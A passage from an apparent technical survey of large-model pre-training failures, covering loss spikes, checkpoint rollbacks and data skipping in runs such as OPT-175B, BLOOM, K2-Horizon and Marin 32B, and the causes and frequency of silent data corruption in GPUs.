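One bug appeared in a run on about a thousand GPUs, where an alert on the size of the gradient went off after more than 3,000 steps. Engineers spent five days repeating experiments and swapping components without finding the cause. With OpGuard, finding it took about 15 minutes. The code that updated the embeddings had a race condition, meaning that the result depended on which of several threads finished first, and it corrupted a few rows when certain rare patterns of tokens appeared. The loss curves of the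 faulty and correct runs first differed at step 3,081, by only 0.00001.

ByteDance's engineers used OpGuard on 20 production failures, and it located the fault in all of them. The time savings are less certain, because the engineers gave only rough estimates of their times with OpGuard, while the manual times run from the opening of a ticket to a proposed fix. On a new model, OpGuard also tends to report 2 to 10 harmless differences, such as unused padding, until engineers add rules to ignore them.

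The usual mode slows training by 25% to 45%, and checking every operation nearly doubles the time, so engineers use it on replays after something has gone wrong. A lighter mode, which adds about 1%, runs during training to look for faulty chips. Replays on fewer machines can also miss the problem. One failure occurred on 1,024 machines but not on 512, because the smaller replay left out the machine that caused it.

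### Restarting or going back further

After a spike, the simplest active response is to restart from the latest checkpoint and change nothing. This works if the cause was temporary, such as a brief hardware fault. It can also work if the run was barely unstable, because rounding differences may put the replay on a slightly different path.

If the latest checkpoint already holds an unstable state, the spike is likely to return. On the largest K2-Horizon model, five of the six replays from step 199,500 that reached step 199,538 spiked there or within the next four steps. The team then rolled back to step 196,000, and that replay passed the same point without a spike. *K2-Horizon* mentions no change to the data or settings. One plausible explanation is that rounding differences had more than 3,500 steps to build up instead of 38. The instability remained, though, and new spikes appeared a few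 hundred steps later.

When a system replays training exactly, restarting from a checkpoint won't avoid a loss spike unless something else changes. PaLM's run would have repeated the spike bit for bit, however far back its engineers went, so they changed the data.

### Skipping data

Data skipping usually combines a rollback with a jump forward in the data:

1. Find the step at which the spike began.
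2. Choose a checkpoint from some distance before it.
3. Restore the weights, optimizer state and learning-rate position from that checkpoint.
4. Move the data loader past the suspect batches.
5. Resume training and watch the loss as the run passes the original point.
6. If the spike returns, go back further or skip more data.

Suppose a spike begins at step 10,100, and the engineers return to step 10,000 and skip 400 batches. Step 10,001 then trains on batch 10,401 instead of batch 10,001. The batch number stays 400 ahead of the step number until another skip widens the gap. An investigator who wants to know which batch the model trained on at a given step needs a record of every skip before that step.

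The amount of discarded text can be large. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, trained on batches of 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens each. Skipping 400 steps at that size removes

400 × 2,048 × 2,048 = 1,677,721,600 tokens,

or about 1.7 billion. If a single batch set off the spike, only about 4.2 million of those tokens were involved. The same skip at K2-Horizon's batch size would remove 13.4 billion tokens, although that is still less than 0.1% of its training data.

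Skipped data can still be used later. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the 300-billion-parameter model Ling, describes a method that needs no rollback. When the system detects a spike, it cancels that update and puts the batch back at a random later point in training. This also gives a rough test of the data, because if the text alone caused the spike, another should occur when the batch is used again.

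### PaLM's spikes

PaLM is the best-known case of data skipping. Google's paper on the model, *PaLM* (Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues, 2022), reports that the loss spiked roughly 20 times and that the engineers restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike. *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities* (Bekman and Foreman, 2024) describes "dozens" of spikes at irregular intervals. It adds that the engineers never found the root cause, but got past the spikes by restarting and skipping the batches they suspected.

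As the previous section noted, the same batches caused no spike when the engineers trained on them again from a different checkpoint. The text could still have contributed, since replaying those batches from the exact original state would have produced the spike again. Both results fit the view that a spike requires a model in a vulnerable state and a batch that triggers it.

The rollback and the skip also happened together, so PaLM's record can't show how much each contributed. After going back 100 steps and skipping data, the model has different weights and a different optimizer state when it reaches the step where the loss spiked. Skipping may have helped by removing a problematic batch, or only by changing the sequence of updates.

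### The 2026 batch-skipping test

*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, from October 2026, tested a more selective procedure on small language models, based on a suggestion by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The software calculates the average and standard deviation of the losses from the last 1,000 steps. If a new batch's loss is more than seven standard deviations from the average, the software skips the batch and restores an earlier optimizer state. For example, with an average loss of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 0.05, it would skip any batch with a loss above 3.35.

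Skipping only postponed the spikes. After each skip, the average output logit soon began to swing sharply again and the loss spiked within a few steps. Going back to the second-to-last optimizer state rather than the last made no real difference. The researchers conclude that the instability lay in the parameters and the optimizer state, and that removing the batch did not fix the underlying problem.

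This is good evidence that bad batches alone are not enough to explain the spikes, at least in these models. It is weaker evidence against the approach of PaLM's engineers, who went back about 100 steps. This procedure undid only one or two, so the model was still almost as unstable when it trained on the next batch. The models were also unusually prone to spikes because they used high learning rates and normalisation layers without a learned scaling factor.

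Skipping data got PaLM past individual spikes, but new spikes kept occurring, as they did in the small models.

When the researchers ignored the 0.2% of tokens with extreme losses, the major spikes disappeared, but the model's training loss improved more slowly, presumably because some of those tokens were worth learning from.

### Lowering the learning rate and clipping harder

Engineers can also lower the learning rate instead of changing the data. This raises the curvature at which training becomes unstable, so it acts on the state of the run as well as the trigger. It also slows learning, and a permanent cut changes the rest of the planned schedule. Ling's system lowers the rate only briefly, when cancelling an update hasn't ended a spike. *Every FLOP Counts* reports a better training loss with both measures, but the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

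Clipping harder means lowering the cap on the overall size of the gradient. This has limited effect with Adam, because halving every gradient halves both m and √v and leaves the step almost unchanged. A cap protects the run only when it shrinks an unusual gradient relative to the ones before it. The largest K2-Horizon model had a cap of 1.0, which took effect on 1.5% of steps in the first phase of pre-training and 0.5% in the second, and its loss still spiked in both phases.

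There is also little time to react. The K2 team looked for early warnings in the size of the gradient and found a clear signal only in the last ten steps before a spike. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of the gradient's size during those steps nearly doubled the odds of a spike. The team suspects this rise may already be part of the spike.

Some responses to a spike change the training procedure temporarily. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a special routing mode that switches on after a spike. The developers don't leave it on throughout training because it adds about 20% to training time. However, they permanently limit certain values inside the network to the range from −10 to 10.

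### Why some teams roll back only for wide spikes

Most spikes don't need any of these responses. Half of those in the first phase of K2-Horizon's largest pre-training run lasted four steps or fewer. With a checkpoint every 250 steps, a restart repeats about 125 steps on average and adds the start-up time. That is a lot of time to spend undoing four bad steps from which the run would probably have recovered anyway.

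*K2-V2* recommends looking at the width of a spike as well as its height. The team had found that wide spikes sometimes hurt the model's later performance on tests, so it rolled back for those and let narrow ones pass. *Every FLOP Counts* draws the same distinction and reports that wide spikes can push benchmark results close to random guessing. These observations come from practice and cover only benchmark performance, so we can't tell from them whether a narrow spike can leave a lasting change in how a model behaves.

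The K2-Horizon monitor applies this rule with its two thresholds. It triggers a rollback only if all ten losses are above 0.97, which rules out brief spikes, and at least one is above 1.2, which rules out a loss that is slightly raised but stable. A jump to 5 that lasts three steps therefore does not cause a rollback. Neither does a loss that stays at 1.1 for a hundred steps, although a more sensitive test would alert an engineer.

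The choice of checkpoint needs some care too. K2-V2 rounds the step of the detected spike down to the nearest multiple of the checkpoint interval:

rollback step = ⌊spike step / interval⌋ × interval

Suppose the system saves a checkpoint every 250 steps, the loss starts rising at step 1,745, and the detector responds at step 1,754. Rolling back to the last checkpoint before the detector responded would restore step 1,750, which the system saved during the spike. The K2-Horizon monitor instead counts back from the first flagged step, which in this example would restore step 1,500.

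The K2-V2 and K2-Horizon monitors track only the training loss, so they can miss serious damage. Chen and colleagues note that a model can lose abilities while its training loss looks stable. ByteDance also tests recent checkpoints on separate machines, typically every 1,000 steps, and may roll back if the results are poor. Chen and colleagues counted 3,589 of these evaluations over 30 days and 19 training runs, which revealed 156 critical regressions.

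A single evaluation of one large multimodal model took more than four hours before the team sped up the data transfers. The run could train for over 800 more steps in that time. A rollback would discard those steps as well, and it is only possible if the team still has a checkpoint from before the damage began.

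## What public training logs record

Only a few developers have published detailed records of large training runs. *ML Engineering* (2024), an online handbook by Bekman and Foreman, lists public logbooks, including those for Meta's OPT-175B and for BLOOM, both from 2022. The teams behind two later projects, Marin 32B (2025) and K2-Horizon (2026), also documented their interruptions and changes closely. On-call engineers kept a diary of OPT-175B, BLOOM's engineers wrote notes on their problems and fixes, and Marin's team wrote a retrospective. The K2 team logged the loss at every step, including the steps it later discarded.

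### OPT-175B

Meta built OPT-175B to roughly match GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, and trained it on 992 GPUs. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that hardware failures caused at least 35 manual restarts over two months. Each time, the engineers paused the run, tested the machines, removed the faulty ones and resumed from the last checkpoint.

The team also estimates that there were 70 or more automatic restarts, which nobody counted. It subtracted the 35 manual restarts from the more than 100 machines it replaced. This assumes that each restart removed exactly one machine, so the estimate misses restarts that removed none and double-counts those that removed two. Manual and automatic restarts together come to about one hardware restart every 14 hours.

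*OPT-175B*, an online profile of the model, estimates that the job was running 52% to 59% of the time. Part of that range comes from disagreement about the run's length. The logbook covers 63 days, from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, while Susan Zhang, the paper's first author, gives 56 days. The team abandoned an earlier configuration in November and began the final run in the middle of that month, so the difference may depend on which start one counts.

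The loss also diverged repeatedly. The engineers could usually recover by rolling back to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate. To choose the checkpoint, they monitored the fp16 loss scaler, which software lowers whenever a gradient overflows, and the size of the final layer's outputs. During a divergence, the scaler fell rapidly to zero while the outputs grew sharply. The engineers looked for checkpoints where the scaler was still at least 1 and after which the outputs shrank instead of growing without limit.

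The written recipe had the learning rate rise to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ over the first 2,000 steps and then decline steadily to a tenth of that. The actual schedule was much less regular. In a later talk, Zhang said that during one stretch the team cut the peak rate from 9.0 × 10⁻⁵ to 6.0, then 5.4, then 4.0 × 10⁻⁵, raised it back to 6.0 × 10⁻⁵, and then cut it to 4.5 and 3.0 × 10⁻⁵. These changes clearly affected the validation loss, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not trained on.

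The team also lowered the gradient clipping threshold from 1.0 to 0.3 early in the run, which helped with stability. Resetting the loss scaler ended some divergences but not others. To deal with the divergences, the engineers also moved to a newer version of Megatron, NVIDIA's software for training across many GPUs. The new version sped up training and reduced the growth of the values inside the network. A software upgrade can therefore affect how a run behaves even when the model and its data stay the same.

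In one experiment, the team tried to replace the Adam optimizer with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which does not use Adam's running averages. The engineers first tried to imitate SGD by changing Adam's settings, but later discovered that one of the changes had never taken effect, which made the results void. A log of the intended settings would have misdescribed those attempts. When the team switched to actual SGD, progress soon stalled, and they went back to Adam.

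Some effort before the final run was similarly wasted. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes that draws on the developers' presentations, attributes several failed early runs to a bug in the code that splits the model across GPUs.

Meta released the full 114-page logbook, along with what Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* describes as all its notes on the development process. The engineers kept the logbook as an ordinary document, with the newest entries at the top. According to one entry, quoted by a commenter in a forum thread started by nharada, the cloud provider "fat fingered and deleted our entire cluster" while trying to add spare machines.

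A diary like this records reasons and accidents that a loss curve cannot show, but it is hard to turn into statistics. Zhang and colleagues do not say how many times they rolled back, and they refer readers to the logbook for the exact clipping changes.

### BLOOM and the failed 104B model

BLOOM is a 176-billion-parameter multilingual model from BigScience, a collaboration of hundreds of researchers (*BLOOM*, 2024). Before training it, the engineers spent several months on a 104-billion-parameter model that kept diverging. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* calls that effort a complete failure.

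The engineers tried many remedies on the 104B model. Starting from smaller random weights made training much more stable but did not solve the problem. Halving the learning rate to 3 × 10⁻⁵ helped until about step 11,500, when the loss spiked sharply and took about 2,000 steps to recover. The engineers also rolled the run back and skipped data, such as the batches for steps 8,401 to 8,800. Changing the random seed usually moved the instability to another point in the run, which again suggests that the cause was an unstable training state rather than a particular batch. They also tried a lower β₂, a longer warm-up and a different ratio of width to depth.

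Bekman and Foreman (2024), in *Understanding Training Loss Patterns*, name two main obstacles, fp16 and data containing a lot of garbage. Fp16 can only represent numbers up to 65,504, so even 256 × 256 overflows. For the 176B model, the engineers switched to bfloat16, cleaned the data much more thoroughly and added a normalisation layer after the embeddings.

These changes worked, but the engineers made all three at once and on a model of a different size, so we can't tell from the two runs how much each one mattered. Hugging Face attributes most of the success to bfloat16 and notes that OPT-175B had also been very difficult to train in fp16.

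BLOOM trained on 384 GPUs, with 32 more in reserve, from March to July 2022. According to *Understanding Training Loss Patterns*, its loss curve was close to perfect, with a single spike that recovered in 200 steps. At BLOOM's batch size, those steps covered about 840 million tokens, or 0.24% of its training data.

Writers who describe frequent loss spikes in BLOOM's training may be confusing it with the earlier experiments. Bekman and Foreman also show the loss curve of a 13-billion-parameter BigScience model from 2021, which had many spikes, some very large. Around step 29,050 of that run, the loss rose from about 2.8 to 8.7 within 20 steps and took roughly 500 steps to recover. The engineers discussed possible causes but reached no definite answer.

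The 13B run also shows how a gap in the logs can prolong a hardware problem. A GPU with a memory fault crashed the job while nobody was watching. The scheduler started the next job on the same machine, and that job crashed immediately. The error messages did not identify the machine, so the engineers could not tell the scheduler to avoid it. They had to ask the cluster's administrators, who confirmed the fault. To fix this, the engineers had each machine write its own log file.

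The final 176B BLOOM run went smoothly largely because the engineers had learned from months of failures on another model. Those failures are part of BLOOM's development history, but a log of the 176B run alone would not include them. Someone who read only about that run would therefore underestimate how hard BLOOM was to train.

### K2-Horizon

The records for K2-Horizon allow much more exact counts. The K2 team published training logs for all six models in the family and used the same detector to count spikes in each, both on the accepted trajectory and on erased branches. The largest model has 375 billion parameters, uses about 23 billion of them for each token, and was pre-trained in two phases.

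| Model | Spike episodes kept | Spike episodes erased | Rollbacks | Deepest rollback (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 65 | 2 | 3 | 6,005 |
| 3.7B | 225 | 1 | 1 | 453 |
| 7B | 403 | 106 | 43 | 22,124 |
| 32B | 100 | 5 | 13 | 2,747 |
| 36B | 30 | 3 | 5 | 2,072 |
| 375B, phase 1 | 83 | 184 | 29 | 4,217 |
| 375B, phase 2 | 71 | 38 | 11 | 3,761 |

In phase 1 of the largest model, 69% of the spike episodes were on erased branches, so a loss curve for the accepted trajectory would not show them. The share fell to 35% in phase 2. The 184 erased episodes are not 184 separate problems, because a spike that recurs when the run replays the same steps is counted each time.

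The 375B model's deepest rollback discarded 4,217 steps, or about 141.5 billion tokens at 33.6 million tokens per step. The 7B model went back further, by 22,124 steps or about 441 billion tokens. The computation needed to train on a token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters in use, so the two rollbacks wasted similar amounts of computation.

Differences in training data can't explain why the 3.7B model spiked more than the 36B model, or the 7B more than the 32B, because the models in each pair trained on the same batches. The 3.7B and 36B models also had the same batch order, peak learning rate, batch size and weight decay. Including erased branches, the 3.7B model had 226 spike episodes and the 36B model had 33. The 7B model had 509 and the 32B model had 105, although the 7B model's learning rate was twice as high. Particular batches may still have triggered individual spikes.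 Some of the gap between the 3.7B and 36B models may come from the 36B model's sparse design, which the 3.7B model lacks.

#### The loss monitor

A program checked the 375B model's loss every 30 minutes, each time reading the previous 35 minutes of steps. The five-minute overlap made a spike less likely to fall between two checks. The program sent the run back to a checkpoint when the stricter of its two tests was triggered, using the thresholds of 0.97 and 1.2 described in the previous section. The looser test looked at five steps at a time, with thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99, and when it was triggered the program only notified the engineers.

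Because the check runs every half hour, a run can train for up to half an hour after a spike before anything happens, and most of that training is then lost. The thresholds are fixed, so they work only while the normal loss stays well below them. After the team changed the data mix for phase 2, the average loss rose from 0.88 to 1.10, and it was still 0.98 at the end of the phase. With the original thresholds, ordinary steps would often have been above 0.97, and a single step above 1.2 could have triggered a rollback. *K2-Horizon* notes that the thresholds need retuning when the loss shifts, but gives only one set.

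#### The stretch from step 199,500

Late in phase 1, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555, and it took a long time to get training past that point. As the previous section described, replays from step 199,500 kept spiking at almost the same place until the team rolled back to step 196,000. In one of those replays, the loss passed 9 at step 199,540 and the run stopped three steps later. The monitor acts only after ten high-loss steps, so an engineer or some other check probably ended that attempt.

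Four later resumes from step 199,500 also got past this point. They presumably used the new checkpoint that the run had saved at that step after the rollback. If so, two different model states had the same step number.

The loss then spiked at later steps, near 199,860 and 199,900, and again near 200,520, about 20 steps after the checkpoint at step 200,500. The run resumed from that checkpoint more than forty times and got past that point only after a rollback to step 200,000.

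The monitor can resume from the same checkpoint any number of times. The team deliberately set no limit so that an engineer could see from repeated failures at one step that the checkpoint may be bad, and then decide how far to go back. In this case, the run made more than forty attempts before a rollback to an earlier checkpoint solved the problem. Forty replays of 20 steps waste only about 800 training steps, but each replay also requires restarting the whole job.

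These repeated attempts barely affect the rollback count, because the team classes any return of up to 250 steps as a restart rather than a rollback. The forty resumes from step 200,500 add nothing to the 29 rollbacks in phase 1, but if most of them ended in a spike, they make up a good part of the 184 erased episodes.

#### The change between phases

The most drastic change to the 375B run was the planned reset of the optimizer state and learning rate between phases. Phase 2 also used a new data mix, with a larger share of web text and with worked reasoning about code in place of some source code. The loss was higher afterwards, but the two phases' losses are not directly comparable because the new data may have been harder to predict. The lower rate of spikes in phase 2 does not show that resetting the optimizer helped, because the data and the stage of training also differed.

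The step counter also restarted at one in phase 2. Phase 1 has 210,000 steps and phase 2 has 240,000, so every step number in phase 1 also occurs in phase 2. A log entry from this run needs to give the phase and branch as well as the step number.

Training was much more stable in the next stage, mid-training, when the team used more carefully selected data, longer documents and a learning rate that soon fell to a tenth of its peak. Over 57,000 steps, the run restarted 30 times and rolled back three times, by at most 1,249 steps each time.

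#### The earlier K2 models

K2-V2's spikes came mostly early in training, unlike those of most K2-Horizon models. Its learning rate peaked early and then declined gradually, whereas most K2-Horizon models held theirs at the peak throughout pre-training. The exception was the 0.9B model, whose learning rate also declined gradually and which had 91% of its spikes in the first 40% of training. The team suspects that holding the learning rate at its peak allows spikes to continue late into a run. The 0.9B model fits this explanation, but it was also the smallest of the six and trained on far fewer tokens.

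The first K2 release included checkpoints from the model's loss spikes. Researchers could use these to examine the model partway through a spike, which they cannot do with a loss curve. The K2-Horizon release has 380 checkpoints across the six models, organised by training stage.

*K2-Horizon* does not give the total number of restarts in pre-training or of erased steps, and it does not explain the five rollbacks on the 375B model that did not follow a spike. Because the team released its step-by-step logs, other researchers can work out some of these totals. The reasons for a rollback are harder to recover, because a loss log shows where a run resumed but not why someone chose that point.

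### Marin 32B

Marin is a project that trains language models in public. Outsiders could follow the loss of its 32-billion-parameter model during training, and some told the team that the spikes had doomed the run. Marin's retrospective describes the team's strategy as starting early, measuring a lot and making changes along the way.

Hardware availability, not the loss, caused the first changes. The run began on four groups of Google's TPU chips, using spare capacity that Google could withdraw at any time. At step 18,500, one group became unavailable. The team's batch of 8,192 sequences could not be split evenly across the remaining three, so the team reduced it to 7,680. About 2,500 steps later, at step 21,010, the run moved to a reserved set of chips and the batch went back to 8,192.

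The spikes were more frequent than in the project's earlier 8-billion-parameter model, but for a long time they recovered quickly. The team noticed that unusually large weight updates came before large gradients, which in turn came before the spikes. It tried three ways of limiting them:

- At step 56,400, it lowered the gradient clipping threshold from 1.0 to 0.2, close to the normal size of the gradient in this run.
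- At about step 72,200, it began to shrink any update that was more than two standard deviations larger than the average of recent updates.
- It also introduced a rule that skipped such updates altogether.

The retrospective concludes that these measures made the spikes less severe but did not eliminate them. For several thousand steps between about 74,000 and 80,000, the limit on update size was switched off by mistake. This may have contributed to the more serious instability that followed, although the spikes had started long before.

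Around step 80,000, the loss spiked and did not return to its previous level. The rise was small, but the team took it as a sign of lasting trouble. According to Marin's report from the time, they tried skipping the step that had caused the problem, but this did not work. They then rebuilt the optimizer state to give the update filter a history of normal updates to compare against. Training was stable for a few thousand steps before the spikes came back. The team also tried switching to the Muon optimizer while keeping the same weights. This looked promising at first, but the loss later began to climb again.

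Finally, the team changed the model itself by adding QK norm, which limits the size of the attention logits. It resumed from the weights at step 80,000, kept the optimizer state, and raised the learning rate back to its peak over 1,000 steps. The loss jumped at first because the attention layers had to adapt. Marin's report says the loss recovered after about 6.5 billion tokens (roughly 200 steps), while the later retrospective gives about 10 billion (roughly 300 steps). By either figure, the loss recovered before the learning rate reached its peak.

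The spikes then disappeared for the remaining 80,000 steps of that phase. Several other remedies had failed from the same checkpoint, so this is fairly strong evidence that QK norm stopped them. The evidence would be stronger if the team had also tried the same learning-rate warm-up without QK norm. Other large models may not need it, since, according to the retrospective, Meta seems to have trained much larger Llama 3 models without QK norm.

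The largest discarded branch had a different cause. At step 160,000, the team began a final stage in which the learning rate declined and the data included more mathematics, science and other specialised text. It trained for 32,000 steps, or 1.07 trillion tokens, then discarded the result and restarted the stage from step 160,000. Counting the discarded run, about one in seven of the tokens that Marin 32B processed in its main stages did not contribute to the final weights. That is far more than in K2-Horizon's deepest rollback.

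The discarded stage had two faults, neither of which was an instability. First, the training data contained test questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The team had already changed its code to exclude them, but the cluster still held an older copy of the data. Surprisingly, this lowered the model's score on the standard version of the test to about 22 points below that of the weakest comparable model. The leaked questions used a different format, and the model assigned the standard format a very low probability. A record of the code would have wrongly indicated that the training data was clean.

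Second, the software shuffled the data badly, using a simple formula that could place similar documents close together. Near step 190,000, the training loss moved to a new level and stayed there, much as it would after a spike from which it never recovered. The validation loss did not change, so the team concluded that the data had shifted and the model was fine.

For the second attempt, the team replaced the shuffling method and most of the mathematics data, and added more Python code at about step 174,000. The score on GSM8K rose from 54.7% to 69.1%, and on HumanEval, a programming test, from 29.3% to 42.7%. Choosing one branch over another can therefore change a model's abilities a good deal, at least when the data changes too, but these results don't isolate the effect of a restart or rollback.

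Marin's records explain changes better than the other three, and they include mistakes that the team could easily have left out. They are less precise about smaller events. The retrospective includes no count of hardware restarts or of updates the filter skipped, and its token totals exclude the short diagnostic runs.

### How representative these runs are

These runs do not give a reliable rate of spikes or rollbacks for large models in general. OPT-175B and the 104B model used fp16, which newer runs mostly avoid. BLOOM and the 375B K2-Horizon model both used bfloat16, but BLOOM had a single notable spike while K2-Horizon needed 40 rollbacks in pre-training. The definitions of a spike also differ. Bekman and Foreman identified BLOOM's spike on a chart, while the K2 team counted every rise above a statistical threshold.

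It's hard to say whether public training logs overstate or understate how often large runs have problems. Closed laboratories may have fewer problems because they have often trained several models of similar size and can learn from private failures, whereas Marin's team was scaling up an 8B recipe. But they may have more because they tend to use larger clusters, which break down more often. Developers also choose which runs to document, and a difficult run gives engineers more to write about but may be more embarrassing to publish.

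All four records mainly cover the loss, the hardware and the settings. The OPT team tested the finished model for toxic language and stereotypes, and the K2 team ran safety tests at the end of development. Neither team's report compares the model's behaviour before and after a particular spike, restart or rollback. The logs can show that an event occurred and how the engineers responded, but not whether it changed the model's behaviour.

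In the table below, a dash means that the accounts described above give no information.

| Run | Restarts | Rollbacks | Data skipped | Settings changed | What the team published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B (2021–22) | At least 35 manual; an estimated 70 or more automatic | Several, no total | — | Learning rate, clipping, loss scaler, Megatron version; SGD tried and reverted | Paper, code, 114-page logbook |
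| BigScience 104B (2021) | — | Several, no total | Yes, for example 400 steps | Learning rate, random seed, β₂, warm-up, model proportions | Engineers' notes and discussions |
| BLOOM (2022) | — | None for its one reported spike | — | — | Paper, engineers' notes, training charts |
| K2-Horizon 375B (2026) | No pre-training total, but more than 40 from one checkpoint; 30 in mid-training | 40 in pre-training, 3 in mid-training | — | Data mix changed, optimizer state discarded and learning rate restarted between phases | Training logs, checkpoints, data, code |
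| Marin 32B (2025) | — | At least three returns to step 80,000 and one to step 160,000 | Oversized updates skipped, no total | Batch size, clipping, update limits, QK norm, data mix, shuffling; Muon tried and dropped | Live charts, retrospective, code, data, weights |

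## Silent hardware faults: causes, frequency and detection

Training logs mostly record events that someone noticed, such as a crash or a jump in the loss. Silent data corruption (SDC) often causes neither and leaves no entry in the machine's error log. Engineers first studied it in ordinary data-centre processors, and much of what they learned also applies to the GPUs that train large models.

### The first fleet studies

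Facebook, now Meta, began investigating silent errors in its data centres in 2018. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes a case that started with missing files. Before decompressing a file, a program computed its size and skipped the file if the size was zero. The program occasionally computed a size of zero for a file that had contents, so the file never reached the database. The machine's logs showed nothing wrong, but engineers eventually traced the errors to one core of one processor. That core computed the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156, though it computed 1.1⁵² and 1.1⁷⁸ correctly.

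The error came back every time the core did that calculation, which ruled out cosmic rays and other radiation, the best-known cause of silent errors. Radiation can flip a bit in a healthy chip, but such faults are transient and don't keep recurring in the same place. Over more than 18 months, Dixit and colleagues tested hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of processors with silent errors, orders of magnitude more than simulations of radiation had predicted.

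Google's engineers reported similar problems the same year. In *Cores that don't count*, Hochschild, Turner and colleagues (2021) found a few "mercurial" cores per several thousand machines that manufacturing tests had missed. According to the paper's abstract, a small change to the code could make these cores much more or less reliable. In *ITHICA*, Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026) reported that roughly one device in a thousand was faulty across several large operators. At that rate, a cluster of 16,384 chips would contain about 16 faulty ones, although most of the evidence comes from CPUs and the rate for GPUs may differ.

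### How a faulty chip passes its tests

Manufacturers test every chip, but they keep the tests short because testing time is expensive. These tests easily catch a defect that always produces the same wrong output for the same input. Vavelidou and colleagues argue that the defects most likely to escape are those whose effect depends on what else the chip is doing.

One example is a simulated processor in which the signal that marks a number as ready for use is permanently stuck on. The test program loads two numbers and multiplies them twice. The first multiplication starts before one of the numbers has arrived and uses zero in its place. By the second, the number has arrived, and the answer is correct even though the fault is still there. A test that multiplied only numbers already loaded would probably have missed the fault.

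Real defects are also hard to reproduce. Vavelidou and colleagues tested more than 3,000 Google servers that were suspected or known to be faulty, and detected 100 defective ones. Among those they analysed, only one gave errors in a test that used a single instruction. The others failed only on longer sequences of instructions, in some cases a full program. One defect could affect several kinds of instruction, with error rates that differed by up to a factor of a million.

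Chips can also become faulty with use. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 defective GPUs from training clusters at ByteDance. Testing before deployment caught 25% of the SDC cases they tracked. Another 25% appeared within two months, 10% within six months, and 40% about a year after deployment. Once a GPU started making errors, it usually made more over time. The vendor's analysis suggested that sustained heavy computation gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits.

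Zheng and colleagues conclude that wear rather than manufacturing defects caused these faults. The dates alone don't establish this, because they show only when someone first detected an error, and a new workload could expose a defect that had been present from the start. The rising error rates are better evidence of ageing.

Temperature and load matter because some faults only delay a signal slightly, and whether it still arrives in time depends on the chip's voltage, clock speed and temperature. Training keeps chips close to their limits for months, and *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that this can activate weaknesses that factory stress tests would miss. Temperature sensors are little help in finding such chips, though. ByteDance's defective GPUs ran at normal temperatures and clock speeds.

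Other faults appear only with certain inputs or number formats. Zheng and colleagues examined four GPUs that made errors in matrix multiplication, the main operation in training. All four gave correct results in the two 16-bit formats tested, but each failed in at least one 32-bit or 64-bit format, so a stress test that used only 16-bit matrices would have missed the faults. In a related test, one GPU made errors only when the inputs fell within certain ranges, and those errors were smaller than 0.001.

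Even the right inputs may not trigger a fault every time. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, another ByteDance study, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a small model 50 times on a faulty GPU with identical settings, and only one run went wrong. They traced the fault to a matrix multiplication and repeated that operation about 920,000 times. The GPU usually returned the correct answer, −8.58 × 10²⁰, but on rare occasions it returned a number close to zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity.

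### Why error-correcting memory misses wrong arithmetic

Data-centre memory usually has an error-correcting code (ECC). The hardware stores a few check bits with each value and checks the value against them when reading it back. If a bit has flipped in storage, the check bits no longer match, and the hardware can usually repair the value.

Error-correcting code (ECC) protects a value only after the chip has computed it. If a faulty arithmetic unit multiplies 2 by 3 and gets 5, the hardware stores 5 with the correct check bits for 5. Later reads show no error because the stored value hasn't changed. In ByteDance's defective GPUs, ECC error counts did not correlate with silent errors.

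ECC can miss errors even in memory. Lei and colleagues found one GPU in which a single bit of a stored value flipped between the forward and backward passes, and ECC did not detect it.

Many programs also check for infinities and for NaN ("not a number"), the result of an undefined calculation. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, tested how much such checks could catch. They simulated permanent faults in the logic of a data-centre GPU, which took more than three million hours of simulator time. Across 600 million corrupted values, they found:

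| Corrupted value | Share |
|---|---|
| Zero | 50.7% |
| Another ordinary number | 48.3% |
| Infinity or NaN | 1.0% |

Infinities and NaNs were rare because they require every exponent bit to be one, and the faults mostly changed less significant bits. These percentages count corrupted values, and one fault can corrupt thousands of them. A single NaN among them can spread through the network until the loss becomes NaN, so a check for NaN may catch more than 1% of incidents.

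### How often it happens in training

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* attributes six interruptions to silent data corruption (SDC) over about 21 million GPU-hours (16,384 GPUs × 54 days × 24 hours), or one per 3.5 million GPU-hours. That rate is equivalent to about one interruption every 400 years for a single GPU, but the whole cluster had one every nine days on average.

Google's experience was similar. *TrainSDC* (2026) cites the Gemini team's 2023 estimate that SDC would affect training every week or two. Google did not say how many chips it used, so we can't convert this into a rate per chip.

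Salpekar and colleagues reported higher figures for a later Meta run on about 32,000 GPUs, attributing 37 interruptions, or 5.5% of the total, to "numerics/silent data corruption". The overall failure rate they report implies that the count covers about 70 days, assuming eight GPUs per server.

| Record | Events counted | Number | GPU-hours per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (2024) | Interruptions attributed to SDC | 6 | 3.5 million |
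| Later Meta run (2026) | Interruptions attributed to numerical problems or SDC | 37 | About 1.5 million |
| ByteDance, with AEGIS (2026) | Confirmed SDC incidents | 18 | 1.9 million |

AEGIS, a system described below, checks calculations during training. The three rates don't show that newer chips are less reliable, because Meta's second category is broader than its first and ByteDance searched for errors that didn't stop the run.

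All of these counts are minimums. The two Meta figures include only errors that interrupted training, and only three of the 18 incidents at ByteDance caused a visible failure. Engineers can also misidentify the cause when a run stops. In one ByteDance case, a GPU miscounted the tokens going to each part of the model, and the program crashed several operations later with an error message that pointed to correct code. Without further investigation, engineers would have recorded the crash as a software bug.

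There can be fewer bad chips than events, because one chip may fail repeatedly. Meta traced its 37 interruptions to seven machines, and ByteDance traced its 18 incidents to 13 GPUs.

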